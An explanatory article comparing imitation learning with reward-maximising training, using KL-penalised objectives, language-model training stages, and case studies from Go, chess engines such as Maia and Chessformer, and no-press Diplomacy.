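# Training AI to resemble people and training it to maximise a reward

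## The two training targets and how they differ

Developers train most AI systems that write, play games or make decisions towards one of two targets: doing what people do in the same situation, or scoring as high as possible on some measure, whether or not people would act that way. Many current systems get both kinds of training. A language model, for example, first learns to predict human text and then trains further for reward. The two targets can produce quite different behaviour from the same starting network, which matters to anyone who relies on a system to act roughly as a person would.

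Both kinds of training adjust a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each output or action a system could choose next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the options are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the options are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

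People give different answers to the same question, and some answers are more common than others. The human distribution describes how often people produce each possible output in a given situation. Suppose a question has three possible answers, people give A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a scoring rule gives 1 point for C and none for A or B. This example is enough to work out what each kind of training aims at.

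### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to match recorded human behaviour. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the job as prediction. The model receives a situation, assigns probabilities to what the person did next, and pays a charge that depends on how little probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The charge is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. If the person answered A and the model had given A a probability of 0.6, the charge is 0.51 nats; had the model given A only 0.1, it would be 2.30. The average charge over the data is the cross-entropy loss:

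loss = −Σ p(y) · ln π(y)

Here p is the human distribution, π is the policy, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) splits this loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the human answers, which reflects how much people vary and which no model can remove. In the example it is 0.90 nats. The second is the KL divergence from people to policy, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model that gave each answer a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 nats, 0.20 above the minimum. Only a policy of 0.6/0.3/0.1 reaches the minimum, so the ideal imitator misses the reward nine times in ten, as people do.

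Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, is imitation of this kind. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write its objective as the same loss, applied to every token of a vast body of documents. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues a text as its sources might have continued it. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. A person answering a question wouldn't write this, but many web pages read like it, and the model had learned to imitate web pages.

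Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data are prompts paired with written examples of good answers. Zeng and colleagues treat it as behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the examples, often another model. According to Lambert, the roughly one million SFT examples behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model, came mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek built about 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1 with the help of an earlier version that had already been trained for reward. In both cases SFT trains the model to imitate, but it pulls the model towards the distribution of another model's outputs, so SFT alone does not guarantee that a model will resemble people.

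Long tasks are also harder for a clone, because a small error can take it into a situation that its demonstrations never covered, where it errs again. Zeng and colleagues cite an older bound on this damage that grows with the square of the task's length. They also cite a recent analysis with a bound that does not grow with length, provided that training minimises the loss exactly, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

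### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no record of what people did. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes it as learning by trial and error, which often takes a vast amount of interaction. Lambert's thermostat earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It begins by flipping the heater at random and gradually settles on a sensible rule. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in much the same spirit. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward:

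expected reward = Σ π(y) · r(y)

With the three answers, this score is the probability of C, so the imitator scores 0.1. Any shift of probability from A or B to C raises the score, so the best policy gives C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it is not caused by a bad reward or poor search. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the objective would still penalise any probability left on an answer other than the best, because it contains no term for variety.

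Training moves the policy toward that optimum by sampling. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, averages the scores over a group of answers to the same prompt. A policy that starts at the human distribution and samples ten answers at a time will draw no C in about 35% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. If people never gave C, a policy that copied them exactly would never produce it, and so would never receive the reward. This is one reason developers usually start RL from a capable imitator.

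One of the two main forms of RL used to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard version, a score one point higher corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers that answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. The target is therefore an answer that people would rate highly, which may be one that few of them would write.

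Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use judges. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some developers use finer scales, such as the one Zeng and colleagues reproduce from a replication of R1: plus or minus 1 for the format, then 2 for an answer that fully matches, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. That score does not depend on how a person would have written the solution. Mathematically, as Fan notes, RLHF and RLVR differ only in where the reward comes from. The source still matters a good deal in practice. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that automatic checks are less noisy than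 human preferences, but that successes may be rare and a check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

### Measuring the distance from people

KL divergence puts a number on how far a policy has moved. It has two versions, depending on which distribution comes first:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/p(y)]

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/π(y)]

KL(π‖p) averages over the policy's own outputs and measures how much more likely the policy was to produce them than people would be. The pure maximiser always answers C, which people answer 10% of the time, so its KL is ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 = 2.30 nats. For someone trying to tell whether a stream of answers comes from people or from the maximiser, each C multiplies the odds in favour of the maximiser by ten. The odds never reach certainty, because people sometimes answer C too.

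KL(p‖π) averages over people's outputs instead. For the pure maximiser it includes the term 0.6 · ln(0.6/0), which is infinite because the maximiser never outputs A, while people do so 60% of the time. If a recorded answer is A, it cannot have come from the maximiser.

The cross-entropy loss used in imitation contains the KL divergence KL(p‖π), where p is the data distribution and π is the policy. Its penalty for leaving out anything in the data has no upper limit, so imitation tends to spread probability over all of the data. RL generally uses the KL divergence with the policy first, which penalises omissions only slightly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) calls imitation mode-covering and RL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

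### Reward with a penalty for moving away

A common compromise subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π‖p)

where β sets the price of each nat of distance. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π* maximises the objective, we take logarithms in its formula and rearrange to get r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/p(y)] + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is largest there. Fan derives the same formula using calculus and shows that the optimum is unique.

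In the example, the penalised policy starts from the human weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and multiplies only the weight of C, by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is 2.72 and the weights add up to 1.17, so dividing by that total gives C a probability of 0.23. With β = 0.25, the factor is 54.6 and C's probability is 0.86.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π‖p) | KL(p‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
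| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Penalised, β = 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Pure maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | infinite |

A and B earn the same reward, so under either penalty the policy keeps the human ratio between them, with A twice as likely as B. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the human distribution as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. An answer that people never give has a prior of zero, so no reward can make the policy produce it. This offers limited protection, because a language model gives almost any string some small probability. If a one-in-a-million output is the only one that earns the reward, a policy with β = 0.05 will produce it 99.8% of the time.

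Real training differs from the formula in two ways. The reference in the penalty is a model, often the one produced by SFT, so it represents people only as well as it imitates them. Training also cannot sum over every possible text, so it estimates the reward and the penalty from samples, and Fan cautions that practical algorithms may not reach the optimum.

Some developers leave out the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, argues that such models move far from their starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. A survey of replications, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other recipes without the term and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and still improved substantially. It also reports that when the developers of Skywork-OR1 tried the penalty, their model stayed close to its reference and its score on a mathematics competition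 stopped rising. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty for models that have already been through SFT, but from time to time replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. With a moving reference, the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. Under the formula, if each round reached its optimum, four rounds at β = 1, each starting where the last one ended, would multiply the weight of C by exp(4) and finish at 0.86, the same as a single round at β = 0.25.

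Even without a penalty, RL does not always move a model as far from people as it could. Suppose B and C both earned a reward of 1. Every mixture of the two would then be optimal, and the one nearest to people, with B at 0.75 and C at 0.25, has a KL of 0.92 nats. C alone, which is the only optimum when no other answer earns the reward, has a KL of 2.30. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) find in *RL's Razor* that RL tends towards nearby solutions because it learns from outputs that the model already produces. They trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL term. Its scores on unrelated tests barely changed, whereas training it by SFT to similar skill on the new tasks made it lose much of its earlier ability. How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task. In a toy problem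 where many labellings counted as correct, SFT on the correct labelling nearest to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL. The distance a model moves therefore depends on which solutions earn the reward and where the examples come from, as well as on the choice between SFT and RL.

### Two senses of human-like

"Human-like" can mean that each of a system's outputs could have come from a person, or that its outputs occur in the same proportions as people's. A system that always answers A meets the first standard, since A is the most common human answer, but fails the second, since four people in ten answer something else. The pure maximiser also meets only the first, since its answer, C, is unusual but one that some people give. A judge in a Turing test, who talks with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person, mostly applies the first standard.

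The two versions of KL divergence correspond to this distinction. KL(π‖p) becomes infinite when a system produces something that no person would, and KL(p‖π) becomes infinite when the system never produces something that people do. If either is zero, the two distributions are identical. Some familiar measures, such as the rate of agreement with individual people, can hide the difference. If people's answers split 60/30/10, a system that always gives the most common answer, A, will agree with the next person 60% of the time. A system that samples answers in the human proportions will agree only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), although it is the better model of the population.

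Whether the spread matters depends on what the system is for. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that it usually does not matter for answering questions. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a user needs only one. They measure success by comparing the reward a policy earns with the demonstrator's. Matching the demonstrator's distribution is sufficient for success, since policies that are close in distribution must earn similar rewards, but it is not necessary. In the example, a policy that answers A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1 earns exactly the same reward as people do, even though it never answers B.

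Joshi and colleagues consider an extreme case in which there are infinitely many questions and every answer counts as correct. A learner can match the demonstrator's reward without seeing any demonstrations, but it cannot learn the demonstrator's distribution. However many demonstrations it collects, the questions can be so varied that most of them never appear in its data, and it cannot infer from the data which answers the demonstrator would favour on those.

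The paper also gives a method for learning to answer correctly without cloning the demonstrator. The method starts with a list of candidate rules for what counts as correct and gives the answer accepted by the largest weighted share of them. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it discards every rule that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the method's own answer. If the true rule is on the list and the demonstrations are always correct, the method makes at most ten mistakes with a list of 1,024 rules, even though it is never told whether its own answers were right. The method is so far a theoretical result, because a direct implementation has to keep track of every candidate rule, which is infeasible for rules as complex as a neural network.

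Joshi and colleagues apply their view even to questions on which people disagree. They would have a model describe the uncertainty in one fuller answer instead of sampling from some population. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarisation a user may care only about the single best output, but they see practical value in the spread of outputs. The spread shows how uncertain a model is, and methods that compare many sampled answers often beat the single most likely one. The case against matching distributions also assumes that there is a reward to maximise. A researcher who uses a model to estimate how many people would answer B needs the proportions, so a system that has learned to answer C would not help.

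## Go and chess: one network design, two targets

Board games allow an unusually clean comparison of the two targets, because winning is an exact reward and online servers keep records of millions of human games to imitate. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained one neural network design for Go twice, once on human games and once by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. Chess researchers have since made a similar comparison with far more human data.

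### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained twin

DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, used both kinds of training. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server called KGS. On positions outside its training data, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network to win, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the original worked better in AlphaGo's search, which looks ahead by trying out and comparing possible continuations. They suggest this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

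The next program, AlphaGo Zero, did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a single network. The input is the current position and the seven before it. The output has two parts: a probability for each of 362 possible moves (the 361 points of the board, plus passing) and an estimate of who will win. Training began with random weights and then repeated a loop:

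1. In each position the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network's move probabilities decide which continuations to explore first, and its win estimates decide which ones look good.
2. The program plays a move according to how often the search visited it. For the first 30 moves it samples in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary. After that it takes the most visited move.
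3. When the game ends, the rules give the winner +1 and the loser −1.
4. The network trains on positions from recent games. Its move probabilities shift towards the search's visit counts, and its win estimates shift towards the actual results.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

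The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone, so the network learns from a somewhat better player. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

For moves, step 4 uses the same cross-entropy loss as imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate its own search, and the reward affects it mainly through the win estimates that guide that search. Silver and colleagues could therefore train a second network to imitate people by changing little besides the data. It had the same architecture and also trained for three days, but on amateur games from KGS, with the human player's move as the target. They also gave much less weight to predicting the winner, because a network trained on a fixed set of human games tends to memorise their results.

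They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and the self-taught network's in 49.0%. A larger self-taught network reached 51.3% after 40 days of training. The first self-taught network predicted the winners of those games better than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, although one sentence in the authors' manuscript gives the opposite result.

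The self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, was much stronger. With search added to both networks, it was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of its training. After 72 hours it won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero's larger network won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had won 60–0 online against top professionals. DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero arguably the strongest Go player in history. These two matches are weaker evidence about training targets than the comparison with the human-trained network, because the losing programs also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways. AlphaGo Lee, for example, had a different architecture, and Master used hand-designed inputs.

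The gap of about five points in move-matching is small compared with the gap in strength. A network that had never trained on a human game still ranked the professional's move first about half the time, though a Go position usually offers many legal moves. Professionals are also trying to win, so training for reward and training on human games often favour the same move. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go knowledge, including several corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variants. It learned in a different order from people, and was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn among their first lessons.

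### Disagreement and error

The 50% figure may not measure human error, although Gavin, a blogger, reads it that way in a short note. He argues that AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time, so top professionals must play suboptimal moves at least half the time. He extends the conclusion to experts in other fields because he thinks Go, with its simple rules and quick feedback, is easier to master than most of what experts do.

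The argument holds only if every position has exactly one best move, but many positions have several. On an empty Go board, a move near one corner is as good as the same move near any other corner. Two flawless players who each choose at random between two equally good moves will agree only half the time. Ties are even more common because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin, so every move that keeps a won game won is optimal against perfect play.

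Strong chess programs disagree about as often. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared the choices of many chess engines on the same positions. The strongest tested versions of Leela, which learns by self-play, and Stockfish, a conventional engine, chose the same move only 47% of the time. By the blogger's reasoning, in more than half of the positions at least one of these two engines would be wrong, though both are far stronger than the players in those games. That is conceivable, but the disagreement alone doesn't show it.

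The Go figure also comes from comparing the professionals' moves with the choices of the network alone, without the search that took its play far beyond human level. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the larger AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 with search. The lower rating is slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo, which beat the European champion.

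Professionals lost 60 games in a row to Master, so they must make mistakes. But counting those mistakes requires estimating how much each move lowers the chance of winning. Counting the moves on which the network and the professional disagree can overstate the number, because equally good moves count as errors, or understate it, because both may make the same error. Another problem, which Gavin concedes, is that his argument treats a game as a set of independent moves.

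### Maia: a chess engine trained on people

DeepMind later applied the AlphaGo Zero method to chess in a program called AlphaZero, and volunteers built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took this network design and replaced the self-play games with human ones from Lichess, a free chess site. The result was Maia, a family of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900 (the average Lichess rating was then 1525). Leela needs no more than 12 million games to go from random moves to superhuman play, so the Maias differ from Leela mainly in the type of games they trained on rather than the number.

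Maia also plays without search. Given a position and the last six moves by each side, it outputs the move it predicts a person is most likely to play. To test it, the researchers drew 10,000 new games from each rating band. They left out the opening moves, which many players have memorised, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played.

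Stockfish predicted between 33% and 41% of players' moves, depending on the version and the players' ratings, and the best Leela predicted 46%. The Maia networks predicted from 46% to just under 53%. Their lowest score, which equalled the best Leela's, came when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

Each Maia did best at predicting players close to the level it had trained on. Chess sites often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but every version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest was usually the best at predicting even fairly weak players. A shallow search makes mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. Maia, by contrast, was better than Leela even at predicting large human blunders.

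Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search shifts its choices from moves a person would play towards moves that would win. But later work found that when a KL penalty keeps search close to a human-trained policy, it can match human moves slightly better than the policy alone.

### Chessformer: Maia-3 and a stronger Leela

Three later models improved on Maia's predictions. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the players' ratings as an input. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which uses a language-model design that treats a game as text, with each move as a token, and was trained on 91 million games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, from May 2026, and a new network for Leela with the same basic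 design.

Chessformer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each token in a transformer draws on information from the others, so the network needs a way to represent which tokens are near each other. Ordinary distance isn't very useful for this in chess, where a rook can act across the whole board and a blocked diagonal may matter very little. Chessformer therefore computes the relations between squares separately for each position. In one part of the Leela network, for example, these relations follow the movements of many pieces early in the game and mostly those of the king near the end. To choose a move, the network scores each pair of starting and destination squares.

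Monroe and colleagues compared the human-prediction models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, again leaving out opening moves and moves made when a player was short of time. The table includes GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model not trained specifically for chess.

| Model | Design | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | A separate network for each rating band | 51.6% |
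| Maia-2 | One network, with ratings as an input | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | A general language model that reads the game as text | 53.7% |
| Allie | A language-model design trained on chess moves | 55.7% (55.9% with search) |
| Maia-3 | Chessformer | 57.1% |

Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, against Allie's 355 million. A version with only 5 million reached 55.4%.

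Monroe and colleagues trained the Leela network on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself, teaching it to predict the moves the earlier Leela's search had favoured. They did not run reinforcement learning themselves. As with the two Go networks, the loss functions were alike, and the difference was whose moves the network learned to predict. In matches of 2,000 games at each of three time limits, Leela was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger with the new network than with an older one of similar size. A 112-point lead corresponds to a score of about 66%, counting draws as half. Leela with Chessformer networks also won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one.

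Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. The evidence supports this well for the architecture, since the same changes helped with both. It doesn't show that one policy can meet both targets at once. Maia-3 and the Leela network have separate weights, and in a position where a 1200-rated player will probably blunder, the most likely move and the best move are different.

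### The limits of move-matching

An accuracy of 57.1% may look low for the best model of its kind, but the maximum is well below 100%. As in the earlier example with three answers, the most a model can score in any one position is the share of people who make the most common choice. Over a whole test set:

highest possible accuracy = average over positions of max p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that a person plays move y, given the model's inputs about the position and the player. The maximum accuracy therefore depends on those inputs. Suppose half the players who reach a position have plenty of time, and 90% of them play A. The other half are short of time, and 70% of them play B while the rest play A. Overall, A accounts for 60% of the moves, so a model without the clock time as an input can reach 60% accuracy at most. A model with it can predict A for the first group and B for the second,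 and reach 80%.

Real inputs do help, but much less than this. Monroe and colleagues found that giving the smallest of their three main models the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and that giving it 31 raised it no further. The benefit was greatest for weaker players, probably because their earlier moves reveal something about how they play. Larger networks helped most with stronger players. Their explanation is that weak play is simple but erratic, so a small network soon learns all it can and accuracy levels off near 50%. Strong play is more consistent but takes a better model to predict. Nobody knows the exact maximum accuracy for either group, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 43% is due to the model and how much to ordinary human variation.

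Accuracy also measures only the model's first choice. A model gets the same score whether it gives the human move a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, as long as no other move ranks higher. These probabilities can matter a lot in play, because a model that always plays its first choice never makes people's rarer mistakes, even when its probabilities for those mistakes are right. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on human games played above the level of those games when it favoured its most probable moves. Errors tend to be spread over many moves, so always choosing the most popular move avoids many of them. In one setting meant to match Allie to an opponent's level, Zhang and colleagues instead sampled moves in proportion to the model's probabilities.

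*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that adding search to a model made it worse at matching players' individual moves but brought its overall mix of moves closer to theirs. The researchers adapted Maia-2 to the games of 16 leading twentieth-century players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. The adapted model matched 45.5% of the players' moves without search and 26.3% with it. To compare the overall mix of moves, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Search reduced the divergence between the model and the players from 0.141 to 0.101. The divergence between two separate sets of games by the same player averaged 0.046.

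The result is suggestive at best. To make the comparison workable, the researchers compressed each move and the position it was played in to a point on a 15-by-15 grid. They warn that search and compression may have smoothed out the differences. A measure of the overall mix of moves can also give a good score when the moves in individual positions are wrong. The version without search always played its first choice, so the obvious alternative, sampling from the model's probabilities, remains untested. Sampling might have produced a more human spread of moves while losing much less accuracy.

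### What the clock adds

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, November 2026) gives firmer evidence on both points. The Maia models don't receive players' remaining time, and their training data exclude positions from the moment a player first drops below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu added time information to a Chessformer design, giving the model the game's time rules, both players' remaining time and the time spent on the last eight moves.

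They tested it against the released Maia-3 on about 1.49 million positions from May 2026, this time including very fast games and time trouble. The new model scored 56.79%, compared with 55.45% for Maia-3, a gain of 1.34 points. In severe time trouble, with less than 5% of the starting time left, the gain was 4.92 points.

The clock doesn't account for all of this gain, because the new model's training data was also different and included kinds of position missing from Maia-3's. On the positions Maia-3 was built for, the gain was only 0.42 points. To isolate the clock's effect, Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller models on the same data, one with the time information and one without. The time information added 0.73 points overall and 2.45 in severe time trouble. In another test, they gave the large model clock readings from unrelated positions, which removed 4.3 of its 4.9-point lead in time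 trouble. This confirms that the model relies heavily on the clock, but the matched pair gives a better estimate of how much clock information helps.

The two smaller models differed by only 2.45 points but played quite differently. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each and used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Human moves lost 60 centipawns on average when the players had plenty of time and 136 in severe time trouble. In time trouble, the model with clock information came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, while the model without it lost 14.9 centipawns less than humans did.

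Blunders in time trouble followed the same pattern. People blundered on 11.6% of the positions, the model with the clock on 11.4% and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the model with the clock the same positions but with plenty of time left, its rate fell to 9.0%. A model without the clock averages over relaxed and hurried players, so it blunders too rarely when time is short. This error matters for practice opponents and for systems that detect engine use. All of the data come from Lichess, and the researchers have not yet tested whether people who play the model find it more human.

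### Inside Maia-2

When a model imitates weak players, it might have less chess knowledge available at a low rating setting, or it might use the same knowledge differently. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) investigates this in Maia-2, which has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upwards. For each position, only the rating setting changes, while the network's weights stay the same.

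They first checked whether Maia-2 stops representing facts about the board at low rating settings. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy barely changed between rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. So even at the lowest setting, Maia-2 still represents a threat when its chosen move ignores it.

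Detecting a threat doesn't guarantee finding the right reply, so the researchers next tried to recover the better move. They froze every layer of the network except the last, which turns the internal numbers into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They retrained this layer to give the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts with enough examples. On new positions in the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

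Two further experiments make it less likely that retraining taught the model something new, which would weaken the result. When the researchers retrained the last layer using only the network's internal states at the highest rating, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the states at low ratings must carry much of the same information in a similar form. A layer retrained for one concept generally did not help with positions that involved others, so the retraining had not simply produced a better all-round player. A different method, which strengthened internal features linked to a concept without retraining Maia-2, raised the share of best moves to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

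At low ratings, a simple readout can usually recover the stronger move from Maia-2's internal state, so in that sense the network still represents it. The experiments do not show that the unmodified model first selects that move and then suppresses it. The rating acts inside the network, before the last layer, and the original last layer turns the resulting state into a weaker move. Jiao and colleagues say that their results do not establish a single mechanism. The experiments used only positions that Maia-2 gets right at higher rating settings, so the result covers only moves already within its ability.

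The finding makes sense because one network had to predict players of every level, and the features that help it predict a strong player's good reply also help it predict when a weaker player will miss that reply. In Maia-2, changing the last layer was enough to recover most of the stronger moves, so an imitator's weak play is poor evidence that the network behind it is weak.

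## Diplomacy: when winning depends on understanding people

In the board game Diplomacy, players need help from one another and have to guess what the others will do, so a program trained without human games, much as AlphaGo Zero was, does badly against people. Researchers at Meta used the game to test whether a program could train for reward and still play in a way that fits with how people play.

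In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its place or support another unit, including another player's. Players therefore form temporary alliances, though only one can win. The researchers studied the no-press version, in which players cannot send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. A player with ten centres, facing six players with four each, scores 51%. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

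### Why self-play is not enough

Theory supports self-play in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the game is balanced, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so a Go program can ignore its opponent's habits.

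This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several possible equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. When they trained groups of ten simulated drivers, separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. Drivers did well with their training partners and worse with drivers from a run that had settled on the other side. When a driver's training also included a few observed moves from the group it was about to join, it was much more likely to learn that group's convention, even though those moves were too few to train a good driver by imitation alone.

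Diplomacy players often have to choose between plans that work only if their allies choose the same one. Suppose two allies want to take a province from a third player. One must attack and the other must support that exact attack. Either ally can take either role, but if both send support, nobody attacks. Self-play rewards any scheme that a program's copies share, but people use only a small part of the possible schemes.

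*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this in DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games. One SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%.

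The researchers also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six copies from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. Both runs used the same method, so a large difference in skill is unlikely, and incompatible conventions are the best explanation for the low scores.

### piKL: search with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a search method that charges players for departing from human habits. They first cloned a policy from human games. This is the anchor policy, τ. Each player in the search then maximises

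expected score − λ · KL(π‖τ)

This is the penalised reward described earlier, with λ in place of β. What is new is that the score of an action depends on what six other players do, and they are adjusting their policies too. The search therefore looks for seven policies that fit together. On each turn of the game it works as follows:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
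2. Each player draws an action from its current policy.
3. A value network, trained to predict scores from positions, estimates what each player would have earned from each of its candidate actions, given what the others drew. The search keeps a running average of these estimates, Q(a), for every action.
4. Each player's policy changes to the one below, and the search returns to step 2.

π(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }

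The sign ∝ means that dividing the right-hand side by its total over all candidate actions gives the probabilities. The number κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds, so the unreliable averages from early rounds have less influence. Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum.

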